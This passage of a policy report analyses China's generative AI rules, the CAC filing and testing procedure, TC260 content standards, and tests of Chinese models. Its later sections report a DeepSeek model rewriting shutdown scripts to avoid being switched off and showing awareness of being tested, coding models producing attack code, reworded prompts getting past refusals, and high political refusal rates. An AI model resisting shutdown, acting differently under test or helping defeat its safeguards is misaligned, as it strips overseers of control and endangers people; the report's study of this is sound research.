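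None of this concerns weapons or loss of control. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, came closest to these subjects in a speech at an internet conference in Qufu on 26 June. He called for laws and ethical standards and said that preventing risk should be a priority, through mechanisms that leave room for experiment and correction. As China Daily (2023) reported the speech, he identified no particular danger. He spoke a month after the CAC had approved the final rules internally.

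This is weak evidence that no company raised catastrophic risk with the CAC, because one could have done so privately. That is less likely because the comment period closed before the heads of Western laboratories signed the extinction statement at the end of May, and because a company asking for lighter rules had little reason to bring up a larger danger.

### Why the CAC gave way

The CAC approved the new text at an internal meeting on 23 May, thirteen days after comments closed. *China's censors back down on generative AI*, a commentary from MERICS, a German research institute on China, ranks the new text among the most heavily amended regulations in the agency's history. Such a quick retreat suggests pressure from above or from other parts of the government, in addition to letters from companies.

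After a meeting on 28 April, the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, issued a statement calling for attention to developing general-purpose AI, creating an environment that favours innovation, and preventing risks, in that order. Because this came seventeen days after the draft, Kawashima thinks it was probably aimed at the draft. Kawashima also supposes that developers and other ministries had reacted strongly against the CAC's text, and takes the six new signatories as partial confirmation. This account is plausible, but it is inferred from dates and signatures, as no record of the discussions between the ministries has come out.

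Those ministries could point to the economy to support their case. China was recovering from its COVID-19 restrictions more slowly than expected, and the authorities had signalled the end of their long crackdown on technology companies, whose help they now wanted. Ye gives both as background to the softer rules. In May, a commentary in China Daily (2023), an official newspaper, had warned that the AI industry would probably bear heavy costs under the draft. On 12 July, the day before the rules were published, Premier Li Qiang met leading internet companies. Jia and Wang connect that meeting with the rules' supportive tone, but the CAC had approved the rules internally seven weeks earlier, so the meeting is better evidence of the general mood than of what caused that tone.

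MERICS puts more weight on rivalry with the United States. In October 2022, Washington had restricted exports of the advanced chips that developers need to train large models. The CAC was used to regulating online content with little thought for foreign competition, but its caution on generative AI conflicted with a national ambition to catch up. MERICS also credits Chinese experts, who had called for major revisions to the clauses on training data.

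Neither the chip controls nor the end of the technology crackdown can explain the timing alone. The controls were already six months old when the CAC published the strict draft, and Kawashima traces the end of the crackdown to the spring of 2022. These conditions had probably already made the planning commission and the industry ministry hostile to heavy rules, and the draft gave them something to oppose. Wu, Cheng and the scholars then supplied technical reasons that officials could repeat without seeming soft on security. How much the companies' own submissions contributed is unknown.

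### A homework helper and a laboratory model

Suppose a start-up turns a small downloadable model, like the one Zhipu released in March 2023, into a homework helper that anyone in China can install. The app writes mediocre essays and has no dangerous capabilities, but the Interim Measures apply because it generates text for the public. Pupils will ask it about history and politics, and its answers may reach many of them, so the start-up could not safely assume that the app falls outside the public-opinion test. The start-up must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. It must also handle complaints and report any illegal output.

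Suppose a large laboratory trains a model that can find unknown flaws in power station software and guide a novice through producing a pathogen. Two hundred of the laboratory's researchers use the model, and nobody else does. The third paragraph of Article 2 puts this work outside the Interim Measures. The laboratory does not have to file with the CAC under Article 17, report incidents under Article 14 or undergo inspections under Article 19. If an employee misuses the model, a thief copies it or the researchers lose control of it, no duty in the Interim Measures will have applied.

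If the laboratory later opens the same model to the public, every duty begins at once, because public access triggers the duties regardless of the model's capabilities. California's 2025 statute instead uses a threshold of training computation, so it can apply to a model before any customer has seen it.

Some cases fall between these two. Ye takes the CAC's July statement to mean that products for business customers would get some leeway, and MERICS gives medical diagnosis and industrial automation as examples of exempt uses. An expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account also supported organisations supplying generative AI to other organisations. But the 2022 deep synthesis rules cover services for both businesses and the public, as Sun and Zeng point out, so a seller exempt from the generative AI rules may still be bound by the earlier ones. Models that anyone can download are a harder case.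 Sun and Zeng asked whether the draft covered them, and the final text does not mention them. A developer cannot recall a downloaded model, so a clear answer would matter a great deal if the model were dangerous.

Some rules do apply to research in China. In September 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued trial measures on ethics review, in force from 1 December. An organisation whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas must set up a review committee, and certain projects need a second review by experts. Kawashima finds two kinds of AI project that need this second review: developing systems that can mobilise or steer public opinion, and developing highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where safety or health is at risk. The first extends the CAC's concern with public opinion to research. The second might cover part of the imaginary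 laboratory's work, if someone gave the model that sort of job. Neither covers a general-purpose model simply because it is very capable.

In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities and form emotional ties with users. Like the 2023 rules, they apply to services offered to the public in China, as a commentary by Han Kun explains. The objections were also similar. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* translates comments by a compliance manager at a securities firm, who accepted that such products were high-risk but expected AI companies to protest together about the burden.

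### Whether "national security" covers a catastrophe

A defender of the Interim Measures could argue that their general wording already covers catastrophic harm, because mass death would plainly go against both Article 1 and Article 4. Article 1 of the final text, unlike the draft, lists protecting national security and the public interest among its purposes. Article 4 forbids content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism, and it protects people's physical well-being.

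The reply is a good one for a public chatbot. If Ernie Bot gave out instructions for making a nerve agent, officials could act without a new regulation. They could treat the instructions as forbidden content under Article 4 and hold Baidu to its duty under Article 14 to stop and remove them. They could then inspect the company under Article 19 and suspend the service under Article 21 if Baidu refused to fix the problem.

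The reply fails for the laboratory model because Article 2 exempts organisations that do not serve the public from the whole text, including Articles 1 and 4. A broad phrase in one article cannot extend the regulation beyond its scope. The Chinese state has other laws and other ways of stopping a laboratory if it learns of a danger. But the Interim Measures do not require the laboratory to look for dangers or report them to anyone, so the state would have to learn of them by other means.

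Even for public services, the July text is of limited use against catastrophic risk. It covers content and what users do, but a system could escape its developer's control without producing any forbidden content. No article requires a provider to find out whether its model could help with a weapon or evade oversight.

Article 16 leaves more room for rules on catastrophic risk. It requires ministries to write further rules for different types and grades of service, and a ministry could in principle base a grade on capability. Duan and colleagues expected stricter requirements for some high-risk services to follow. But Sun and Zeng thought the concern behind the CAC's 2023 draft was that someone would use chatbots to spread sensitive or false information, manipulate public opinion and stir people to collective action.

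## How a model is tested and filed before public release

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and a filing. In practice, officials also question the model, sometimes over several rounds, before the public can use it, though Article 17 does not mention this step. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, reconstructs the procedure from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through filings. The lawyers contradicted each other on several points, partly because the CAC kept changing the procedure. One of them said that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later".

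A public chatbot usually goes through two procedures. First, the company enters its algorithm in the registry that the CAC set up for recommendation software, a step that is largely a formality. The company must then file the model itself, and the authorities test it as part of that filing. Industry anecdotes suggest that officials sometimes also require this second filing for products meant only for business customers.

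The CAC approved the first eight products on 30 August 2023. That summer some lawyers called the procedure "security assessment 2.0", because the authorities were relying on a 2018 assessment for new technologies that also involved the police. The standards committee TC260 did not release a preliminary draft of its tests for models until October, and the final version followed in February 2024. Outsiders therefore have no published standard for judging what Ernie Bot and the other seven had to do.

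### From application to filing number

Suppose a start-up in Guangzhou has trained its own model for a homework helper. The city government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the steps.

1. The start-up notifies the provincial office of the CAC and receives a filing form.
2. It prepares the documents that the form asks for.
3. It assesses the model, writes up the results and creates test accounts for the officials.
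4. It hands the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. Provincial officials review the documents and run their own safety tests. If they are not satisfied, the start-up revises the documents or adjusts the model and submits again.
6. The CAC in Beijing reviews everything a second time, including the model's technical performance. It then issues a filing number or makes the start-up file again.

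The filing documents include the safety assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for the people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company may do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it does the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts must sign the report.

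The start-up has to give officials two test accounts, one with its content filters on and one without them, so that they can see what the model would write if the filters failed.

No official source describes what the officials ask. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content comes first, and some said the CAC had outsourced the questioning to other institutions. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and the start-ups Moonshot and 01.AI had been through a mandatory review. The article, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, describes officials putting batches of questions to each model, many of them politically sensitive. Some concerned President Xi, according to Davies's Euronews report *Communist AI?* (2024).

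Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices test models or just forward the paperwork. The Guangzhou guide shows that Guangdong's office does test them, but other provinces may differ.

Scholars also disagree about whether this process amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang has written that many firms now only have to register their assessments with local CAC offices, while Sheehan's Carnegie Endowment paper describes something closer to licensing. Sheehan's description fits the evidence better for a company with its own public chatbot, because a regulator that can keep a product offline indefinitely has the main power of a licensing authority. One lawyer said that a company cannot really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, but some companies may have to keep doing this for a long time.

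Zhang's description does fit a lighter route that now exists alongside the full one. If the start-up had built its homework helper by calling another company's already filed model over the internet, it could register with the provincial office instead, without having to submit a safety assessment report.

### After approval

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) adds an approved service to a public list, which it updates every few months. The company must then display the model's name and filing number prominently in the product or on its details page, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

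After approval, a company must have a procedure for reassessing its model whenever it makes an "important" update, though the technical standards do not define "important". Companies also submit some changes to the regulator. In November 2026 Apple completed a filing that extended its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline on the page of Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). But the CAC reported only one amended filing for September and October, when more than a thousand services were on the list. Developers update their models far more often than that, so they probably handle most updates through their own reassessments and informal contact with officials.

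The list has grown quickly. The table combines the CAC's latest notice and Bit Wise's figure with two secondary records of earlier notices, Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The 2023 figure is the 2024 total minus the new filings in 2024.

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered by the lighter route | Source |
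|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 | | Digital Policy Alert |
| August 2024 | 190 | | Bit Wise |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 | Digital Policy Alert |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

These figures don't give a failure rate, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. In May 2024 the technology site 36kr counted 305 models in China, about 45 percent of which had been filed. However, academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them.

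The volume has strained the CAC. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was thinking of sorting models by risk and reserving the full procedure for the riskier ones. In August 2024 the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline filing and cut companies' costs.

### Enforcement

App stores did some of the earliest enforcement. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. The store told developers that their apps lacked the licences needed to operate in China (quoted in 解石坡 and 赵攀 of the law firm Han Kun, 2023, *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*). It relied on the deep synthesis rules, which were already in force.

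In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against abuses of AI applications, and failure to file or register was among its first targets. By early July officials had taken action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, according to the CAC's report on the first phase, carried by the news agency Xinhua. That total includes products with weak content filters, missing labels or other violations, and the CAC did not say how many were unfiled. Huawei's app store now checks for a filing before it accepts a generative AI app, which may do more than the remote chance of a fine to deter small developers from skipping the process.

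The campaign's second phase targeted what people were making with AI. The CAC's September report on this phase lists 5.61 million deleted items, 49,000 penalised accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. Its examples include faked disaster footage, celebrities' faces on other people's bodies, disturbing cartoons for children, and vulgar reworkings of *Journey to the West*. Several AI agents had produced obscene material, and the CAC said that operators who refused to correct such problems faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure. Neither report names a company punished for failing to file or describes a model with dangerous capabilities.

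### The standards behind the tests

The Interim Measures are relatively abstract, as Bit Wise points out in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*. A company cannot tell from the phrase "effective measures" how clean its training data has to be. The figures are in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, usually called TC260-003. The final version, dated 29 February 2024, directs companies to assess their models using its methods and submit the assessment report when they file.

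TC260 based its May 2024 draft of a national standard on TC260-003, according to CSET's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, an English translation of the draft. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the final version, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally only recommended, but its introduction says that it supports filing, registration and testing, so a company that ignored it would put its application at risk.

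Developers helped write both texts, so they had a say in the tests their own models would face. TC260-003 lists Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Zhipu, SenseTime and MiniMax among its drafters. The later text lists DeepSeek but not Zhipu.

The main thresholds are the same in both standards. "Clean" in the table means free of the 31 risks that the standards list.

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Required result |
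|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample of no fixed size | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by people | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% clean |
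| Answers to risky questions, checked by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | At least 90% clean |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The 90 percent threshold applies to the model's unfiltered output, so a company cannot meet it by adding a keyword filter to a model that falls short. Under the standards, the company still needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and should update its question banks monthly.

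The questions a model should answer include ones about China's political system, its history, and its heroes and martyrs. A chatbot that refuses anything political would fail this part of the test, so the developer has to teach it answers that officials will accept.

TC260-003 is less strict than its numbers make it look. A company that misses a requirement can explain why and describe its plan for meeting it, in which case the model is reported as partially meeting the standard. The size of the question bank is only a recommendation. The national standard adds detail on how an assessor should check each point, but in its introduction to the English translation, CSET doubts that officials can enforce the more demanding parts while Chinese companies are competing so hard and updating their models so fast.

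### The 31 risks

Both standards sort the risks into five groups.

| Group | Risks | What they include | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, harm to national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false information, other banned content | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health or other traits | 50 |
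| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health, defamation, misuse of someone's likeness or personal information | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medical advice | 2 | Gross inaccuracy, answers that do not help the user | 20 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so a company can decide how to use the other 870 in a bank of 2,000.

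China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reads the standard as putting the regime's political security first. The list of risks supports this reading, since the political group comes first and requires 200 keywords for each risk, compared with 100 for each in the second group. But the list also contains a good deal of ordinary consumer protection, and the question bank is more balanced, with at least 450 questions on discrimination and 400 on the political group. Several risks in the political group, such as terrorism and pornography, would concern a regulator in any country. China Media Project also contrasts the questions with standard tests on suicide or radicalisation, but the list does cover extremism and harm to mental health.

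All 31 risks concern the content of the training data or the model's answers, not whether the model can do something dangerous.

### Deception, self-replication and weapons

TC260-003 does mention such abilities, in one sentence of its general provisions. There, TC260 tells providers to pay attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI with the "ability to deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify", and to focus on the danger that people may use generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The April draft of the Interim Measures had named only malware. Within a year, the regulator's technical advisers had put weapons and an early form of loss of control into a document that every applicant had to read.

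That sentence has no test attached to it, because it is in chapter 4 and the assessment covers chapters 5 to 8. The start-up in Guangzhou does not have to write a question about pathogens, measure whether its model can deceive anyone, or report that it has considered these risks. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu are listed as drafters of the document, along with several universities and state institutes, but the list does not show who proposed the sentence.

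GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard that now guides filings, covers less about catastrophic risk than the text it grew out of. It omits the earlier text's references to AI that deceives or replicates itself and to the use of AI for malware or weapons, and it contains no explanation for the omission. TC260 may have thought the subject belonged in its AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document it had published in the meantime.

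Some of its clauses deal with security in a more technical sense. Companies must regularly inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and must watch for attacks through users' inputs. Services used in critical infrastructure need protection suited to the risk. These clauses protect the model and its users from attackers and faults, but do not require companies to assess what an attacker could do by using the model in the normal way.

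### What a 90 percent pass rate can measure

A test of 1,000 questions measures common failures well. If a model gives clean answers 90 percent of the time, a random sample of 1,000 will usually estimate that rate to within about two percentage points. This is accurate enough to compare two versions of a model, or to tell whether its users will often encounter insults and false rumours.

The same sample is nearly useless for rare failures. Suppose that a model gives a disastrous answer once in every 10,000, and that each answer is independent of the others. Any one answer is harmless with probability 0.9999, so all 1,000 sampled answers are harmless with probability

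0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905.

The testers would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the service then gave ten million answers a day, about a thousand of them would be disastrous. The testers would need to ask about 30,000 questions to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one disastrous answer before release.

Catching one bad answer would not change the result either, because a model that gives one in 1,000 still scores 99.9 percent. The pass rate gives every failure the same weight, so an insult to people from a particular province lowers the score as much as a recipe for nerve gas. If a company put only the minimum 20 questions about physical and mental harm into a bank of 2,000, its model could fail all of them and lose about one percentage point.

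Companies write the test questions to provoke bad answers rather than randomly sampling what users ask, so a failure that is rare in ordinary use may turn up often in the test, but only if somebody thought to ask about it. A company could include questions on weapons under terrorism or physical harm, but nothing requires it to, and a model that helped with a pathogen every time would pass if no question covered the subject. The company may also have trained the model on the questions it uses for the score. The national standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it, and does not require a separate set for the final score. The officials' own questions are a check on this, though probably mostly for political content.

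Researchers use a different test for rare and severe failures, called a dangerous-capability evaluation. The testers choose a harmful task, such as planning a cyberattack, and try as hard as they can to get the model to do it, over many steps and with whatever tools a real attacker would have. The aim is to find out whether the model can do the task at all, so one success matters more than 999 refusals. Loss of control is harder to test for, because a model that could deceive people might behave well only during testing.

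*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes that Chinese regulators require evaluations of this kind. Developers would announce in advance which capabilities they will test for, what result would count as dangerous and what protections they would then add. Zhang and colleagues take the numerical thresholds in GB/T 45654-2025 as a sign that regulators are willing to set standards based on capability. That is a generous reading, since those thresholds measure how well a model's answers avoid prohibited content. Their stronger argument is that the CAC already reviews models before public release and can block them, so it could add a capability test to a procedure that companies know.

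Even then, the test would come late, because a company files only when it wants to open a service to the public. Zhang and colleagues therefore want precautions throughout research and development.

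## What content controls do about dangerous capabilities

To pass the filing tests, a developer can change what its model learns from, how the model answers, and what reaches the user. The same methods can be used to stop a model from helping with a pathogen or a cyberattack. Tests of Chinese models suggest that developers have applied them much less thoroughly to weapons and hacking than to politics.

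### How developers make a model comply

Developers begin by choosing what to leave out of a model's training text. They can use software to score documents and discard those with banned material, or they can drop a whole source. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes a CAC report on its 2025 campaign, which said the start-up Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and written strict rules for collecting text from the web. Chinese text online already contained little about protests because censors had been deleting it for decades.

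After its initial training, a model will continue almost any text, so the developer next trains it on examples of approved answers to some questions and polite refusals to others. People or software then rate the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. This training changes the model's weights, the numbers it has learned, so anyone who downloads the model also gets this behavior.

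The last layer is separate software that checks the user's prompt before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the user. It may look for keywords or use a classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into allowed and forbidden. The CAC report praised 360 and DeepInsight for improving software that recognises politically sensitive and pornographic text. Pan and Xu found that some prompts to Baidu's Ernie Bot triggered a suggestion to change the subject, after which the whole conversation disappeared from the chat history. These checks run on the company's servers and do not come with a downloaded model.

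### What carries over to weapons, hacking and loss of control

Developers can use all three methods on any subject. A developer could filter out papers on making viruses more dangerous, train the model to refuse questions about nerve agents, and add a classifier for malicious code. Filtering is the least precise, because much of the same biology is useful for making vaccines, and defenders need to understand software flaws as well as attackers do.

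Expertise in reviewing political content is harder to carry over to dangerous capabilities. A reviewer who recognises a banned slogan at once may miss a worrying step in a laboratory procedure. A company that has built a good political classifier still needs biologists and security engineers to define what a classifier for dangerous capabilities should detect.

Loss of control is a different kind of problem because it can involve actions that a filter for banned content would miss. A system that evades oversight might copy a file, change a permission or falsely report that it has finished a task. Training a model on approved answers teaches it what to say when asked, but those answers are weak evidence of how it will act when it has tools and a goal.

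One recent result complicates that judgement. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, tested a DeepSeek model from August 2026 with and without added guardrails, which block or refuse certain actions. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of relevant cases without the guardrails and 12 percent with them.

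So guardrails can prevent some of the behaviour that raises concerns about loss of control. But to stop a model from rewriting a script, they have to affect its actions on a computer, which the filing tests do not cover. The model also often showed awareness of being tested in Concordia AI's shutdown experiments, so both percentages may differ from those in real use.

### How often Chinese models refuse political questions

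Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in up to 100 separate conversations. Most of the models dated from 2023, but DeepSeek's model and OpenAI's GPT-4o were tested in 2025. The questions came from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages blocked in China. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek's about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time.

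Some answers were worse than refusals. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Less seriously, but oddly, DeepSeek would not give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because an inscription praising Mao Zedong stands nearby.

The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which counts against weak technology as the main cause of the gap. The ChatGLM version that Pan and Xu tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect, and it had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models. This is consistent with regulation raising refusal rates, but it is only one model, and its university origins could also explain the difference. Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown causation.

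*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a newer experiment that tests more directly what the models avoid. The researchers wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organising a petition. They changed only the place names and the word for the government, and compared four Chinese models, four American ones and two small models that anyone can download. The table gives the share of English requests that each group refused.

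| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but declined to give one for Chinese cities. The Chinese models also refused 54 percent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government. The public-opinion test reflects the same concern with mobilisation.

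In Chinese, the difference between home and abroad was much smaller, partly because the models refused outright less often. They deflected in 23 percent of their political answers, for instance by referring users to official channels, compared with 2 percent in English. An auditor who counted only refusals would miss these deflections.

Some of these answers may have causes other than obedience to the CAC. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) also reported that Chinese companies' models refuse more questions about Chinese political figures than about others, but some apparent refusals occurred because the model lacked information about the person. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* reports evidence of censorship bias in every model it covers. Training data may be one reason. Fortune (2026) describes a paper in *Nature* on how Chinese propaganda gets into an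 open dataset that developers use for training, which could also affect American models. Developers can therefore reproduce some censorship without intending to.

### What tests of dangerous capabilities have found

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has tested how readily Chinese coding models help attackers. It chose 15 downloadable models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. The tests covered writing code from a description, rewriting existing code and explaining code. CAICT published results in July 2025 and a fuller account that November.

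One evaluation rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". According to AI Safety in China, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers used more advanced attacks on the safeguards, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time. The models resisted malicious rewriting tasks in 53.7 percent of cases.

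These numbers look poor beside the 95 percent refusal rate that the filing standards require on their own questions, but the two are only loosely comparable. CAICT tested downloadable coding models, which may have lacked the filters on the companies' public chatbots, and code that works in a test may fail against a defended network. CAICT also kept most of its results anonymous, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes, so a customer cannot tell from them which two models were dangerous.

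Concordia's monitoring is broader. The platform it launched in late 2025 tracked models from 15 developers around the world in four areas: cyberattack, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control. Each model gets a capability score, a safety score and a risk index based on both. In the first report, the highest risk index on record had risen over a year by 31 percent for cyberattack, 38 percent for biological risk, 17 percent for chemical risk and 50 percent for loss of control.

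Among Chinese developers, the cyber, biological and chemical indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell, while the biological index for Tencent's Hunyuan climbed steeply. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout. Only 15 percent of all the models refused more than four-fifths of one set of harmful biology questions, and 35 percent refused less than a fifth.

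The main finding of Concordia's report for the first quarter of 2026, published in AI Safety in China that May, was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July. In August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. A change in the tests or the scale can account for part of such an increase, so the increase doesn't establish that danger rose severalfold.

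An index is useful for comparing models that took the same tests, but it can't give the probability of a catastrophe, and it can hide important differences. Suppose an index multiplied a model's capability score by the share of harmful requests it accepts. A model with a capability of 80 that accepted a quarter of them would score 20, as would a model with a capability of 20 that accepted all of them. Yet the more capable model would be far more dangerous if someone got past its refusals. Loss of control is even harder to score because testers have to rely partly on indirect signs such as honesty. In the first report, 30 percent of the models scored below 50 out of 100 on honesty.

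DeepSeek paid for the November 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, but Concordia AI designed the tests and agreed its fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no veto over the findings. The tests compared the model with an earlier DeepSeek version, Zhipu's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. DeepSeek V4 Pro could help a user find and exploit software flaws, though it could not by itself carry out a complete attack on a live target. It scored above human baselines on some biology tests and might make certain laboratory problems easier for a user to solve. Its dangerous capabilities were still below those of the strongest models in all five areas tested, including manipulation.

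The model was weakest against deliberate attacks on its safeguards. When testers adapted their attempts to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Added guardrails recovered between 18 and 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. That protection is absent when someone downloads the model and runs it without the guardrails.

### Whether content work builds useful skills

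Defenders of the Chinese approach can argue that a company that has learned to filter data, train refusals and run classifiers for the CAC is better prepared to do the same for weapons. The methods do transfer, and the biology result for DeepSeek's guardrails illustrates how much outside checks can help. The trend Concordia reported in May 2026 also fits this argument, since refusals and filters are much better suited to misuse than to loss of control. But Concordia's platform also covers American developers, who had the same methods without the Chinese rules, so the trend is poor evidence that those rules produced the improvement.

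Practice at refusing political questions does not seem to make refusals hard to get around. Liu and colleagues ran a separate test with 144 requests for help with authoritarian politics. When the Chinese models refused an English request, an automated search for new wording got them to help 74.5 percent of the time. Only Claude and Gemini were both strict and hard to get around, though they did not refuse the most. These results are preliminary, but they count against the idea that years of political filtering have given Chinese companies unusually sturdy safeguards, because the test used the kind of request these companies have practice refusing.

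It is also unclear whether the Chinese models are much more cautious about politics than about other harms. Liu and colleagues compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity, and found that the gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points wider for politics. But when they split the eight models into two groups in every possible way, about a quarter of the splits produced a difference at least that large. The difference also disappeared when they left out two of the American models.

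The case that content controls prepared Chinese institutions to work on dangerous capabilities is somewhat better. CAICT works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part in its tests, and in 2026 it invited them to register for a new round in June and July, with certificates for those assessed. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included questions on "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which got a chatbot through the first round of approvals in 2023, now tests models for deception and self-replication. The February 2026 edition of those tests, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, adds ways to reduce the risks. Chinese institutions can clearly work on both content controls and dangerous capabilities, but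 it is much less certain that they learned to do one from the other, since a research laboratory with good engineers could have started on dangerous capabilities without ever filing a chatbot with regulators.

### Whether content work takes effort away

Content controls could instead leave engineers less time to work on risks from pathogens and malware, because they must spend it on banned topics. This is plausible because filing is compulsory, and a small company with one safety team will probably do the compulsory work first. ChinAI, introducing an interview with the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, notes that Chinese rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

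CAICT's November 2025 report says that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considers the risk very severe but unlikely soon. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group also checked the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6 percent of it touched on sensitive categories. ChinAI reports that CAICT called this a "new type of content security risk". In that test, specialists who could have looked for dangerous abilities in one of China's most capable models looked for sensitive content instead.

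Chinese AI companies publish few safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026, as summarised in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found published safety results for only 31 of the releases, and only nine had results out by launch day. These figures are weak evidence of how much testing companies do, because companies submit their filing assessments to officials and may also test for weapons or hacking capabilities in private.

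American companies do not have to satisfy the CAC, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. Removing the content rules would therefore not guarantee that Chinese companies did the missing safety work, since they might just as easily assign the engineers to the next product.

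Content control has not visibly crowded out all other safety research in China. Concordia counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). But most of the research groups are at universities, which don't have to get chatbots approved, so we can't tell from the count whether content control displaced other safety work inside the companies. That would require the companies' safety budgets and staff numbers, divided between political content and dangerous capabilities.

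## What Baidu, Alibaba, Zhipu and other developers said and did about catastrophic risk

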